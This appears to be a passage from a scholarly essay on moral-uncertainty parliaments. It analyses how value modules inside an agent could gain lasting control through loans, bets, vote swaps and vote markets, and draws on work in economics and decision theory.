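The modules would have to differ in patience. Moral theories can, since one may count future people's welfare fully while another discounts it. The designer of a learning system can also give each objective its own discount factor, though *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* argues that combining them consistently takes rewards that depend on the past as well as the current state. A module that discounts no less than its rivals can still act patiently if its best opportunities come late, which is why Theory 2 in Lloyd's example lends. But its motive for lending ends when the opportunity arrives,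 whereas a constant difference in discount factors favours the patient module in every period.

Whether modules receive fresh income matters as much. A donor with a single fortune is like the two modules that receive nothing new, where the impatient one's influence shrinks to almost nothing. A parliament that allots seats by credence for every new decision works more like an economy with wages. If it also forbids borrowing, a patient module can't push an impatient one below its fresh share, however patient it is. This protection is weaker if modules can save without limit. In Becker's model, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, which stops the patient household's wealth from growing forever. With a fixed return of 3%, the patient module's savings would keep growing, and its rival's 50 fresh units would make up a shrinking part of the total.

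Debts also have to be enforced. Courts do this for households, but modules have only the mechanism that divides influence inside the agent. If that mechanism keeps no record of debts, no module has a reason to lend. Each module then keeps its fresh share, but the modules lose useful bargains such as the one worth 1,100 points to each side. As long as the agent's evidence and credences stay the same, Lloyd's theory does not prevent an impatient module from pledging its share indefinitely.

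### Votes that members can save but not borrow

*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) describes a voting system for committees in which each member gets one new vote at every meeting and can cast it or keep it for later. The side that casts more votes wins. Members can therefore save votes for the decisions they care about most, without having to lend votes to anyone or rely on a promise.

In the simplest case, two members meet twice and care equally about both meetings, and the strength of each member's preference on each decision is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each member should vote at the first meeting only if their preference strength is at least one half. By Casella's formula, this raises a member's expected utility over the two meetings from 0.25 to about 0.28. The system usually helps with more than two members too.

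A member who arrives at the last meeting with two votes against one decides it alone. Over a longer period, however, casting saved votes uses up the advantage. Suppose module A saves its vote for ten periods while module B casts one vote in each. From the eleventh period on, A can win by casting two votes each time, but it receives only one new vote per period, so its saved votes run out after ten wins. A has then lost ten decisions and won ten. Casella makes the same point about committees, where one member's use of extra votes at some meetings gives the others more influence at other meetings.

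Experiments with human voters in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) support this. A minority and a majority could save votes over a series of decisions. As theory predicts, the minority won occasionally, when it cared a lot and the majority cared little. The majority could usually outvote it, so the minority never came close to lasting control. Since the argument depends only on the supply of votes, it should also apply to modules with the same voting rules.

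Casella forbids borrowing partly because a member who ran out of votes would cause practical problems. She says the ban makes little difference to her results. Another of her reasons, more relevant here, is that the ban keeps members who serve limited terms from using up their successors' power. A moral theory that an agent comes to believe later is in a similar position to those successors. If the older theories could sell votes from future decisions, the new one might have much less influence than it otherwise would.

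### The lender's route and the borrower's route

A lender can gain control while every module keeps to the rules. In the example with 100 periods of pledged income, the patient module directs about 82 of every 100 units. If a majority of units decides each question, the patient module decides them all. The impatient module could escape by borrowing and spending nothing for 100 periods, until its debt was cleared, but a module that discounts the future at 0.95 a period won't choose to do that. This doesn't quite meet the strict definition of lasting control, because the impatient module could undo it under the rules, but the result is the same as long as that module's ranking doesn't change. Without a limit on borrowing, the impatient module couldn't escape even this way.

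A module that borrows influence usually ends up with less of it. Suppose that in the 45/35/20 parliament, A borrows six seats from C for one session and gives C six of its own in the next. A holds 51 seats in the first session and wins every vote. In the second, the seats are split 39, 35 and 26, and any two modules can outvote the third.

If the parliament can change its own rules by majority vote, however, A can use the first session to pass a motion that cancels the debt and makes its 51 seats permanent. This works only if the borrowed seats are enough to change the rules, the change takes effect before repayment is due, and C cannot recall the loan. If C foresees the plan, it will refuse to lend its seats, or will lend them only for votes on specific matters.

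A patient module can also be this kind of borrower. Suppose a module values each unit equally and could gain one extra unit in every future period by taking control of the rules. That gain is worth 19 units today at a discount factor of 0.95, and 99 units at 0.99. Patient modules normally have more reason to lend, but they also gain the most from a single loan that lets them rewrite the rules. A designer therefore can't identify dangerous borrowers by their impatience.

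Forbidding loans doesn't fully solve this problem, because saved votes can serve the same purpose. A module that has stored ten votes can spend them all on one motion to change the rules, after which it no longer needs the reserve. A designer can prevent this by not letting any vote change how seats are allocated or debts are enforced. A patient lender could still gain control under rules that work as intended, so stopping it also requires a limit on debt. If the impatient module in the earlier example can pledge at most 10 periods of income, it keeps 45 of its 50 units.

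## Bets between modules about what will happen

A bet moves influence between possible outcomes, much as a loan moves it between periods. One module gains influence if an event happens, and its rival gains influence if it doesn't. Modules might bet because they disagree about how likely the event is, or because they agree on the odds but care more about what the agent does in one outcome than in the other. Either kind of bet can leave one module with nearly all the influence, even if every module made it willingly.

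### Weights that reward good predictions

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved a theorem about bets of the first kind. They consider a machine that acts for two parties, such as two people or two countries, with different goals and beliefs. Before the machine starts, the parties choose its policy, a rule that fixes what it does after any series of observations. Each party scores a policy by its own utility and beliefs.

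In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half a cake and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

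A robot with fixed weights can't make this bet. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits every cake, whatever its colour. Outside that range, it gives every cake to the same person. At either boundary, two options tie, but one person expects no more than 20 however the robot breaks the tie.

In general, after observing o, a machine with a Pareto-optimal policy chooses the action a that maximises

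w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(a) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(a)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(o) is the probability party 1 assigned to these observations, given the machine's past actions. E₁(a) is the utility party 1 expects from the action after updating on the same observations. The machine therefore multiplies each party's weight by how well that party predicted the observations. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice ends up with 90% of the weight and Bob with 10%. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20.

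In the proof, the parties can always let a coin toss decide between two policies, so the pairs of expected utilities they can achieve form a convex set. Any Pareto-optimal point of such a set maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own initial beliefs.

Imagine a single decision-maker who thinks a hidden coin has determined which of two worlds she is in. With probability w₁ the world works as party 1 believes and only party 1's utility counts, and with probability w₂ the same is true of party 2. Her expected utility equals the weighted sum from the first step, so the best policy for her is also the best for the machine.

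Finally, she updates by Bayes' rule. After she observes o, her probabilities for the two worlds are proportional to w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o), the weights in the formula. The machine doesn't have to believe in the hidden coin. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the paper, that the process resembles Bayesian updating in its algebra but means something quite different.

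If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the common factor cancels and the weights never change. This gives Harsanyi's fixed-weight rule as a special case.

### How quickly the weights can shift

Suppose two value modules start with equal weights, and the first assigns a probability of 0.6 to each thing the agent then observes, while the second assigns 0.5. Each observation multiplies the ratio of the first module's weight to the second's by 1.2. The first module has 86% of the weight after ten observations and about 97% after twenty. If it had started with 10%, the two weights would be roughly equal after twelve.

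This assumes an unusually lucky run, because events with a probability of 0.6 should fail to happen four times in ten. Suppose instead that the agent watches a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The first module assigns heads the correct probability, and the second assigns it 50%. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first module's weight to the second's by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. After 12 heads and 8 tails, the first module has only 60% of the weight, and it typically needs about 180 flips to reach 97%. But an agent that runs for years will make far more than 180 observations, and the more accurate module's weight approaches 100% as long as the disagreement continues.

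If the modules disagree strongly enough, one observation is enough to give one of them almost all the weight. When one module assigns a claim 99% probability and the other assigns it 1%, learning whether the claim is true leaves the module that was right with 99% of the weight and the other with 1%. The claim can be trivial, as in Critch and Russell's example of a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. If the modules agree about everything else, no later observation changes the weights.

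How much influence the loser keeps depends on the modules' utility functions. If both have logarithmic utility, the agent divides its money in proportion to their weights, and the loser directs one unit in every hundred. If each module values every unit equally, and both use the same scale, the module with the larger weight directs all the money. The winner then stays in control, because the loser could regain weight only by predicting better, and the modules have no predictions left to disagree about.

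The loser would then want to renegotiate. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. Inside an agent, a fixed policy could enforce the bet even if the loser was unwilling. A parliament that allots new seats by credence for every decision would not enforce it, but its modules would also get only 20 each in a case like the cake.

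### What happens to bad forecasters in markets

Traders can produce the same shift without anyone writing the theorem into a policy. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a market with two possible states in each period and an asset for each state, which pays out only if that state occurs. The traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so they all save the same fraction of their wealth. Each divides its savings between the two assets in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to the two states.

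If the two modules that disagree about the coin traded in this way, and each had saved 50 units, the first would put 30 on heads and 20 on tails, and the second would put 25 on each. If the coin lands heads, the 100 units are split in proportion to the bets on heads, which total 55. The first module gets about 54.5 and the second about 45.5, a ratio of exactly 1.2, as in Critch and Russell's formula.

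The result does not depend on logarithmic utility. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. He found that among equally patient traders, those who predict badly lose their wealth to those who predict well. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a version for every Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. In such an allocation, any two traders i and j satisfy

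u′ᵢ(cᵢ) / u′ⱼ(cⱼ) = k × (βⱼ/βᵢ)^t × Pⱼ(o)/Pᵢ(o)

where c is a trader's spending in period t, u′(c) is the value to that trader of one more unit, β is the discount factor and k is a constant. If j is as patient as i but predicts better, the right side eventually grows without limit. Trader j can't spend more than the whole economy produces, so the value of one more unit to j can't fall to zero. The left side can therefore keep growing only if i's spending shrinks towards zero. The traders' attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives.

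The formula also shows that patience can make up for bad predictions. Blume and Easley rank traders by a survival index, which is the logarithm of the discount factor minus a measure of how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, believing that it is fair lowers the index by 0.020. A discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95 raises it by 0.041. A patient module with the wrong belief would therefore drive out an impatient one with the correct belief.

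Blume and Easley show that when all traders are equally patient, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with all the wealth, even if every trader is wrong. This can make the group's forecasts worse. Suppose the coin is fair, and two modules put the probability of heads at 0.60 and 0.35. With equal wealth, their average is 0.475, which is closer to the truth than either forecast, but the module at 0.60 gradually gains all the wealth. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate trader removes the benefit a group gets when its members' opposite errors cancel.

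These results require complete markets, in which traders can bet on every event that matters. Blume and Easley show that the results can fail when some bets are unavailable. Limiting the events modules may bet on could therefore keep an inaccurate module in place, but it could also remove an accurate module's advantage.

A module that wins bets gains influence over the agent's values as well as its forecasts. Giving more weight to the better forecaster usually makes sense for forecasts, but being right about coin flips is no evidence that a moral theory is true. An agent that shifted power on that basis could end up following a theory to which it gives very little credence.

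### Can parts of one agent disagree about facts?

Critch and Russell proved their theorem for separate parties who know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that rational people with the same prior beliefs can't disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge. Rational parties who continue to disagree after that must therefore have different priors. This is plausible for two countries, but less so for the modules of one agent, which share its senses and memory.

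Some theories rule out such disagreement by assumption. Lloyd, whose property rights theory treats moral theories as traders, stipulates that each one holds whatever beliefs about the future the agent's evidence best supports. The modules then always make the same predictions, so Critch and Russell's weights never change. In a learning system, the modules might disagree if the designer gave each objective its own model of the world, because two models trained on the same data can still make different predictions. Applying the theorem to such a system is a conjecture, but the mathematics would still apply if the system chose its policy using the modules' separate beliefs.

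Even modules with the same evidence about the world can disagree about evidence for moral theories. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent has 100 units to spend, has equal credence in two theories, and can ask an infallible oracle which is true. The theories score a unit of each of three goods as follows.

| Good | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −10 |
| Y | 9 | 9 |
| Z | −10 | 10 |

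Without the oracle, the modules agree to spend everything on Y, and each scores 900. If the agent consults the oracle, the theory the oracle endorses receives all the credence and therefore all the money. Lloyd assumes that each module is certain of its own theory, so each expects the oracle to agree with it and expects to score 1,000. Both will give up as much as 100 points to consult the oracle.

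This is a bet for total control, and the modules accept it only because each is sure of winning. If they gave each theory an even chance, as the agent does, each would expect to score 0 after the oracle had answered, so they would refuse to consult it even for free. Lloyd adds in a forum comment that the losing module can stay as certain as before, but it no longer receives any resources. Few people would object to that result, because an infallible oracle takes influence only from the false theory.

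### Agreement for opposite reasons

When modules disagree about facts, their agreement to bet is a poor reason for the agent to allow the bet. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) discuss this problem in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* as "spurious unanimity", a term they take from the economist Philippe Mongin. They imagine a town that unanimously supports renovating its pedestrian mall. Half the residents want the tourists and business they think it will bring. The other half think it will make the centre more pleasant without bringing crowds. Everyone knows that half the town will be disappointed, but they disagree only about which half.

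The cake bet has the same defect. If the true probability of a red cake is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, a total of 30, while splitting the cake gives them a total of 40. At least one of them does worse with the bet for any p, and both do if p is between one third and two thirds.

Blume and colleagues prove more generally that if two traders disagree and both consume something, an allocation that is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs can't be Pareto-optimal under any single set of true probabilities. They also prove that, when traders are equally patient, an allocation that is Pareto-optimal under the true probabilities never lets anyone's spending fall towards zero, provided everyone had some to begin with. The disappearance of bad forecasters is therefore a drawback of letting people bet on their disagreements, and restrictions such as borrowing limits may be worth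 having.

Regulating bets is difficult because nobody knows the true probabilities. In one example, two traders with logarithmic utility put the probability of an event at 0.6 and 0.4. An even division is better for both than their bet only if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, one of them gains from betting.

An agent is in a better position than the regulator because it has its own credences. It could allow only bets that improve every module's prospects according to those credences. The cake bet would fail this test at any value of p. But the agreement to consult the oracle would also fail, since by the agent's credences it lowers each module's expected score from 900 to 0. An agent that applied the test strictly would turn down free and perfect information about which of its moral theories is true. It could make an exception for moral evidence, but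 its modules could then stake all their influence on questions they are certain to disagree about.

### Selling votes in a small universe

The second kind of bet passes this test easily, because the modules agree on the odds. In 2014 Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and moral uncertainty, described a deal between two imaginary people. Tom is a utilitarian who cares about the whole future, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about her own near future. They are equally unsure whether the universe can support an unimaginably large amount of computation or only about 10^120 operations. Tom agrees to give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is the smaller one, and Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger one. Tom accepts because extra money would do so much more good in the larger universe.

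Dai then applied this to the moral parliament. Delegates who care about a vast future would sell their votes in a small universe to get more votes in a large one. Physicists now think the smaller figure is about right for our universe. If a person's parliament had made such deals while the question was still open, delegates who care little about a vast future would now control it.

A numerical example shows how little a module might accept in exchange for its influence. Suppose a vast-future module and a near-term module each control 50 of an agent's 100 units, and both think the universe is equally likely to be large or small. The near-term module values a unit at 1 in either case. The vast-future module values a unit at 1,000 if the universe is large and 1 if it is small. The vast-future module agrees to give up all 50 of its units if the universe is small in return for 5 extra units if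 it is large.

| | Vast-future module | Near-term module |
|---|---|---|
| Units directed in the large universe | 55 | 45 |
| Units directed in the small universe | 0 | 100 |
| Expected score without the deal | 25,025 | 50 |
| Expected score with the deal | 27,500 | 72.5 |

Both modules gain from the deal. The vast-future module would have accepted even a twentieth of a unit in exchange for its 50 units. Once the agent learns that the universe is small, the near-term module directs everything. The vast-future module would then like its half back, since units still have some value to it, but the deal does not allow this. If the deal covers all later decisions, the near-term module has lasting control, even though neither module made a mistake or held an unreasonable belief.

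Fixed weights don't prevent this outcome. Suppose a designer rescales the modules' scores so that a unit matters equally to both modules on average across the two universes, then adds the scores with equal weights. In the small universe, a unit is then worth 1 to the near-term module and about 0.002 to the vast-future module, so the near-term module decides everything. In a 2019 forum thread, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called the puzzle a central open problem for the parliament and for moral uncertainty in general, and pointed to a version that applies to maximising expected choiceworthiness.

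In the original case nobody had made a deal. Dai asked whether a person who still cares about the vast future should act as if her delegates had made one. Updateless decision theory gives some support for doing so, because it recommends the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned which situation it was in, and the sale looked best then. Dai did not treat this as settled, and allowed in a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, that a utilitarian may have various reasons to reject the argument. If an artificial agent's modules really do trade, though, the deal would be real, and the agent's designer would have to decide whether to enforce it.

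### Making deals depend on later discoveries

In Dai's case, the vast-future module loses its votes through a sale that depends on what the agent discovers about the size of the universe. A rule that forbids outright transfers of votes and allows only deals that depend on later discoveries, so that the agent can still respond to new facts, would therefore not prevent this loss.

The condition would also have to cover moral discoveries. For example, the deal might return some votes to the vast-future module if the agent's credence in its theory increased. But the modules have little reason to include such a clause. Before the discovery, votes in the small universe are worth almost nothing to the vast-future module, so it would prefer slightly better terms in the large universe to a chance of getting those votes back. The near-term module wants to keep them. Both would therefore choose a deal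 under which, if the universe is small, the agent ignores later arguments for the vast-future theory.

A designer could insist on the clause anyway, but the modules could then bet on the arguments themselves. If each module is certain that its theory is true, as Lloyd assumes, it may expect the agent's later moral evidence to favour it, much as it expects the oracle to. It would then be willing to stake its remaining votes on that evidence.

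### Remaking old deals with today's evidence

In another forum comment, Lloyd answered Dai's puzzle with his rule for contracts about the future. Under this rule, the agent honours only the deals her modules would have made if they had always had today's evidence.

Lloyd's working paper turns this into a procedure. Whenever the agent faces a new choice, she models every choice she has faced so far, including the new one. In the model, each theory has her present evidence and, at every stage, owns a share of the resources proportional to her present credence in it. The theories then trade, and she takes the action their trades would lead to in the present choice.

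This deals with Dai's case directly. If the modules had known all along that the universe was small, they would not have traded anything for votes in a large one, so the vast-future module still directs its 50 units. If the agent's credence in that module's theory later rises to 0.7, the module directs 70.

However, modules can still gain by betting under this procedure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that another 100 units will arrive. In Lloyd's insurance contract, module 1 trades its present 50 units for protection in case they do. The table shows module 1's score, then module 2's, in each case.

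| | No later money | Later money | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 150, 150 | −600, −100 | 0, 100 |
| Deal kept as agreed | 100, 200 | −221, −226 | 35.7, 114.7 |
| Deal remade on new evidence | 100, 200 | −564, −85 | −32.9, 142.9 |

Both modules gain if they keep the deal. But if the agent remakes it when the money arrives, module 2 collects the full price of the insurance and pays out only about a fifth of what it promised. Module 2's expected gain over having no deal rises from about 15 points to 43, while module 1 ends up about 33 points worse off than it would be without insurance.

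If module 1 understood the rule, it would keep its 50 units. The rule doesn't depend on what the agent actually did earlier, so module 1 could spend the units as it liked and still receive the reduced payout. Module 1 would then expect about 17 points. Module 2 would expect about 93, less than the 100 it expects with no deal, so it would have no reason to offer insurance under this rule. The modules would lose a deal that could have benefited both.

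Still, these gains are hard to turn into control. Module 2 wins spending on its favoured option, but its share of the next decision again depends only on the agent's credence. A long series of such bets could make module 1 worse off by its own ranking without taking away any of its seats.

Some bets may stay open for a very long time. Suppose the agent never finds out how large the universe is, and the vast-future module trades all its influence over present decisions for extra influence if the agent ever learns that the universe is large. The near-term module then directs everything for as long as the question stays open. Renegotiating would produce the same deal because the evidence has not changed. Unlike in Dai's case, the vast-future module would still agree to the deal today, so the near-term module is not acting against its rival's wishes and does not have lasting control.

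## Trading and buying votes

Modules can also trade influence between two decisions the agent has to make at the same time. This requires them to have different priorities, but they don't need to be patient or disagree about the facts.

Suppose two modules have 50 seats each and disagree about two matters. Winning the first is worth 2 points to module 1 and 1 point to module 2. Winning the second is worth 1 point to module 1 and 2 to module 2. If a lottery weighted by seats decides each matter separately, each module expects 1.5 points. If each concedes the matter worth less to it, both get 2 points for certain.

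A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, worked through a similar case with unequal shares. If module 1 has two thirds of the seats, its expected score without a trade is 2 points, and module 2's is 1. Under the Nash solution, module 1 wins the first matter for certain and has a one-in-four chance of winning the second, which raises its expected score to 2.25 points and module 2's to 1.5.

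Neither module loses from these trades, because both take part in them. With three or more modules, two can trade at the expense of the rest.

### Swaps that leave every module worse off

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that trading votes makes voters better off because it lets them express how strongly they feel. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that it can make them worse off. Riker and Brams's main example, which Casella and Macé (2020) go through in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, also works in the parliament where modules A, B and C have 45, 35 and 20 seats and any two can outvote the third. The table shows what each module gains or loses if a proposal passes. A proposal that fails scores 0.

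| Module | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Every proposal has two supporters, so without trading all six pass and each module scores 2. B and C can each gain 2 points by trading votes. B gives C its votes on proposal 1, C gives B its votes on proposal 2, and both proposals fail, so A loses 6 points. A and B then make the same kind of trade on proposals 3 and 4, and A and C do so on proposals 5 and 6. Each module gains 2 points from each of its own two trades and loses 6 from the trade between the other two, so all three end with 0.

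A module can't protect itself by refusing to trade. If only A refuses, B and C still make their deal, and A ends with −4. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably beneficial but systematic trading can hurt everyone. According to *The Paradox of Vote Trading: Effects of Decision Rules and Voting Strategies on Externalities*, which extends their result, the problem remains even when decisions must be unanimous.

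These trades harm every module but give none of them control. Afterwards, each module has a majority of the votes on two of the six proposals.

### When swapping stops

Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, asked whether such trading ever ends. In their model, any group of voters can exchange votes on any number of yes-or-no proposals, provided every member would gain if the vote took place immediately after the exchange. Trading stops when no group can make such an exchange. They proved that there is always a series of trades that leads to a stopping point. If every beneficial trade has some chance of happening, the voters are certain to reach one eventually.

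Their proof gives each voter a score, found by multiplying the number of votes the voter holds on each proposal by how much the voter cares about that proposal, then adding up the results. If Riker and Brams's voters start with one vote per proposal, A's score is 18. Each of A's two trades replaces a vote worth 2 with one worth 4, so the score rises to 22. A simple swap between two voters on closely divided proposals always raises both their scores. The scores have an upper limit, so such swaps can't go on forever. More complicated trades can lower a score, and some series of them repeat endlessly, but Casella and Palfrey showed that there is always another series that ends.

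If all the voters can join in a single trade, the final outcome is Pareto-optimal, because otherwise they would all agree to change it. In the example above, A, B and C could together reverse their three trades, but they can't do this if they can trade only in pairs.

Even a Pareto-optimal outcome may not be the one most voters want. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, five voters consider three proposals, and a majority prefers passing all three to any other result. Without trading, all three would pass. After three trades only one does, and nobody can gain from trading further. If there is an outcome that a majority prefers to every other, trading always leads to it only when there are three voters or two proposals.

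Trading also stops if one voter holds a majority of the votes on every proposal. That voter has nothing to gain from any trade, and the others can't change any result by trading among themselves.

A module can get surprisingly close to this position by swapping equal numbers of votes. Suppose the 45/35/20 parliament faces eight matters. A gives C 42 votes on the eighth matter and receives six of C's votes on each of the other seven, also 42 in total. A now has 51 votes on seven matters, and C has 62 on the eighth. Assume each module is equally likely to favour either side of each matter, whatever the others want. Before the swap, each module got its way three times in four, because it lost only when both of the others opposed it. Now the module with the majority on a matter always gets its way, and each of the others does so half the time. A's expected wins rise from six to 7.5, while B's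 fall from six to four. C also gains if it cares more about the eighth matter than about the other seven combined.

Casella and Palfrey assume that voters know which trades would change the result. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, instead models two committee members who swap votes without knowing each other's preferences. Such a swap may change nothing, because the partner may already agree or the vote may not be close. Jones finds that trades usually lower the group's total utility by overriding the majority. An agent's modules are closer to Casella and Palfrey's voters if they can read each other's rankings, but may be closer to Jones's if they were trained separately.

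*Trading Votes for Votes: An Experimental Study* (Casella and Palfrey 2017) tested vote swapping in the laboratory. Participants' vote holdings moved towards the predicted stopping points, but the results only weakly supported the predicted order of trades.

### Selling votes outright

A module can swap votes, giving up influence over one matter to gain it over another, or sell them for something else, such as money for its favourite cause.

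In the 45/35/20 parliament, C can give A a majority by selling it only six votes, which raises A's Banzhaf index from one third to 1. If the modules' preferences are independent, as in the eight-matter example, A's chance of getting the outcome it prefers rises from 75% to 100%, while B's and C's fall to 50%. The price A pays can compensate C for this loss, but A doesn't need to pay B anything.

Under proportional chances voting, the same sale raises A's chance of winning only from 45% to 51% if each module votes for its own favourite. No single vote decides the outcome, so none is especially valuable to a buyer.

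In Newberry and Ord's version, however, delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. This false belief makes delegates more willing to compromise, but it also makes them sell decisive votes for too little. Suppose B and C both oppose A on a yes-or-no question, and A is losing 55–45. C sells A six votes and asks for little in return, because it believes the sale will raise A's chance of winning by only six percentage points. The sale actually gives A a 51–49 victory.

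One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested selling votes as the easiest way to make delegates' agreements enforceable. If delegates only promise to support each other and the votes take place one after another, the delegate who benefits first has no reason to keep its promise. Selling votes avoids this problem because a delegate can't take back a vote it has already transferred.

The same participant doubted that the prices would be very interesting. Votes are valuable when the result is close, but once a decisive vote is traded, the others' price falls to zero. Another participant pointed out that the parliament's lottery is meant to avoid this.

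The fall in price can also weaken the sellers' position before any sale takes place. Suppose A has 45 seats and eleven small modules have five each. A needs to buy votes from only two of them. The other nine will be left with worthless votes, and no module can prevent this by refusing alone. Each therefore has a reason to accept a low offer before another module does. A could then buy a majority for very little, even though all eleven might prefer a ban on sales.

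### A market for votes

*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) studies what happens when voters can buy and sell votes for money before a single decision. No price balances supply and demand in the ordinary way. If one of three voters holds two votes, the third vote is worthless and its owner will sell it at any positive price. If the price is zero, voters want more votes than are for sale.

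They therefore looked for a price at which supply and demand balance on average. Buyers and sellers may choose their orders partly at random, and a random procedure determines which orders go through when the two sides don't match. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- There is an odd number of voters, and each starts with one vote.
- Each voter is equally likely to favour either option and knows only its own preferences.
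- The voters are neutral towards risk and take the price as given.
- An order goes through in full or not at all.

Under these assumptions, there is an equilibrium in which everyone offers to sell except the two voters with the most at stake. Each of those two either offers to sell or tries to buy enough votes for a majority. If any trade takes place, one voter ends up with a majority. With n voters, the probability of no trade is at most 1/(n + 1)², which is under 3% for five voters.

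The price p makes the voter with the second-highest stake indifferent between buying and selling. Let v be what winning is worth to that voter. Buying a majority takes (n − 1)/2 votes and leaves the voter with v − p(n − 1)/2. Selling one vote brings in p, and the voter who gains the majority will still choose the seller's preferred option half the time, so selling is worth p + v/2. Setting these equal gives

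p = v/(n + 1)

This formula holds if the highest stake is at least slightly greater than the second-highest. The cost of a majority is then v(n − 1)/(2(n + 1)), which is less than half of v however many voters there are. Other voters' losses don't raise this cost. If the result carries over to modules, dividing the seats among more of them would not make control much more expensive.

Casella and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with three voters to whom winning is worth 10, 12 and 30. The price of a vote is 12/4 = 3. The voter with the highest stake gains the majority of votes three times in four, and the voter with the second-highest stake gains it the rest of the time. Under plain majority voting, each voter gets the outcome they want 75% of the time, for an expected total of 39. With the market, the expected total is 38.75, and payments between voters don't affect it because they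 cancel out. In this example, the market would produce a higher total only if the highest stake were more than 32.

Casella and colleagues proved that, with enough voters, plain majority voting has a higher expected total than the market. With 501 voters, the highest stake would need to be around 20 times the average of nearly all the others for the market to be better. If voters' stakes are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the market is worse for groups of any size.

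They tested the theory with students at Caltech, in four groups of five and four groups of nine. Each group made 20 decisions. Before each decision, every participant received one new vote and had two minutes to trade.

| Group size | One of the two highest-stake participants gained a majority, all rounds | Same, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 62.5% | 80% |
| Nine | 10% | 20% |

The larger groups were much further from the prediction, probably in part because a buyer needed four extra votes instead of two but had the same two minutes to get them. Prices were higher than predicted at first and fell as participants gained experience. Four sales took place at prices just above zero after someone already had a majority, much as the LessWrong participant expected. The market produced significantly lower total payoffs than majority voting would have in the four treatments where many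 participants had high stakes. Payoffs were significantly higher than under majority voting in only one of the other four.

In these experiments, nobody knew which side had more supporters. *Democracy undone. Systematic minority advantage in competitive vote markets* (2014) studies vote markets with a majority and a minority. In the equilibrium, only the voter with the strongest preference on each side tries to buy a majority. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, however small the minority is. A similar market inside an agent could remove most of the advantage a side gets from having many modules.

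Modules would need something to pay with, which could be money for their causes. A LessWrong participant suggested units of "total say", such as a 1% chance that a module gets its way on everything. A module that spent these units to buy a majority on one matter would have less influence on others. The comparisons of total payoffs would also require a common scale for the modules' scores, which moral theories may lack. Riker and Brams's result doesn't need one, because every module is worse off by its own ranking.

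### What makes the gain last

A vote bought for one decision gives no control over the next. In the Caltech experiments, everyone received a new vote each round, so a participant who wanted another majority had to buy it again. In one market with five participants, the predicted price of the two extra votes needed for a majority was 167 points per round. A module could keep buying majorities only until its budget ran out.

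A permanent seat gives its buyer influence over all later decisions, so the seller should ask for much more in return, but a module that cares little about the future may accept little. Once A has bought six permanent seats from C, it has no reason to buy more. It would sell seats back only in return for something that made up for losing control, and B and C may have little to offer because they no longer decide anything.

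Modules can also create lasting control without transferring any seats. Suppose B and C form a standing alliance in which they vote together on everything and decide their common position by a majority of their own 55 seats. B has 35 of those seats, so it determines the alliance's position, and the alliance outvotes A. B now controls the parliament, even though A has more seats. C might agree if B promises to follow C's wishes on the one matter C cares about most.

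If C can leave at any time, the alliance is fragile. Suppose the modules are dividing 100 units of money, and B offers C 40 of them. A can offer C 50, B can then offer A 60 to abandon C, and so on. Since any two modules have a majority, whichever one is left out can always make a better offer. If C can't leave, the alliance has the same effect as a permanent sale of C's votes. A LessWrong participant compared such an irreversible alliance to a majority that replaces the agent with a successor serving only the majority's values, which would expel the other modules.

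If a parliament resets the shares for each decision, a sale of seats lasts only for that session unless the rules carry it forward. Modules can still swap or sell votes on matters they decide in the same session, so they can still make each other worse off, and one can still buy a majority for that session. Its control lasts beyond the session only if it can use that majority to stop the reset.

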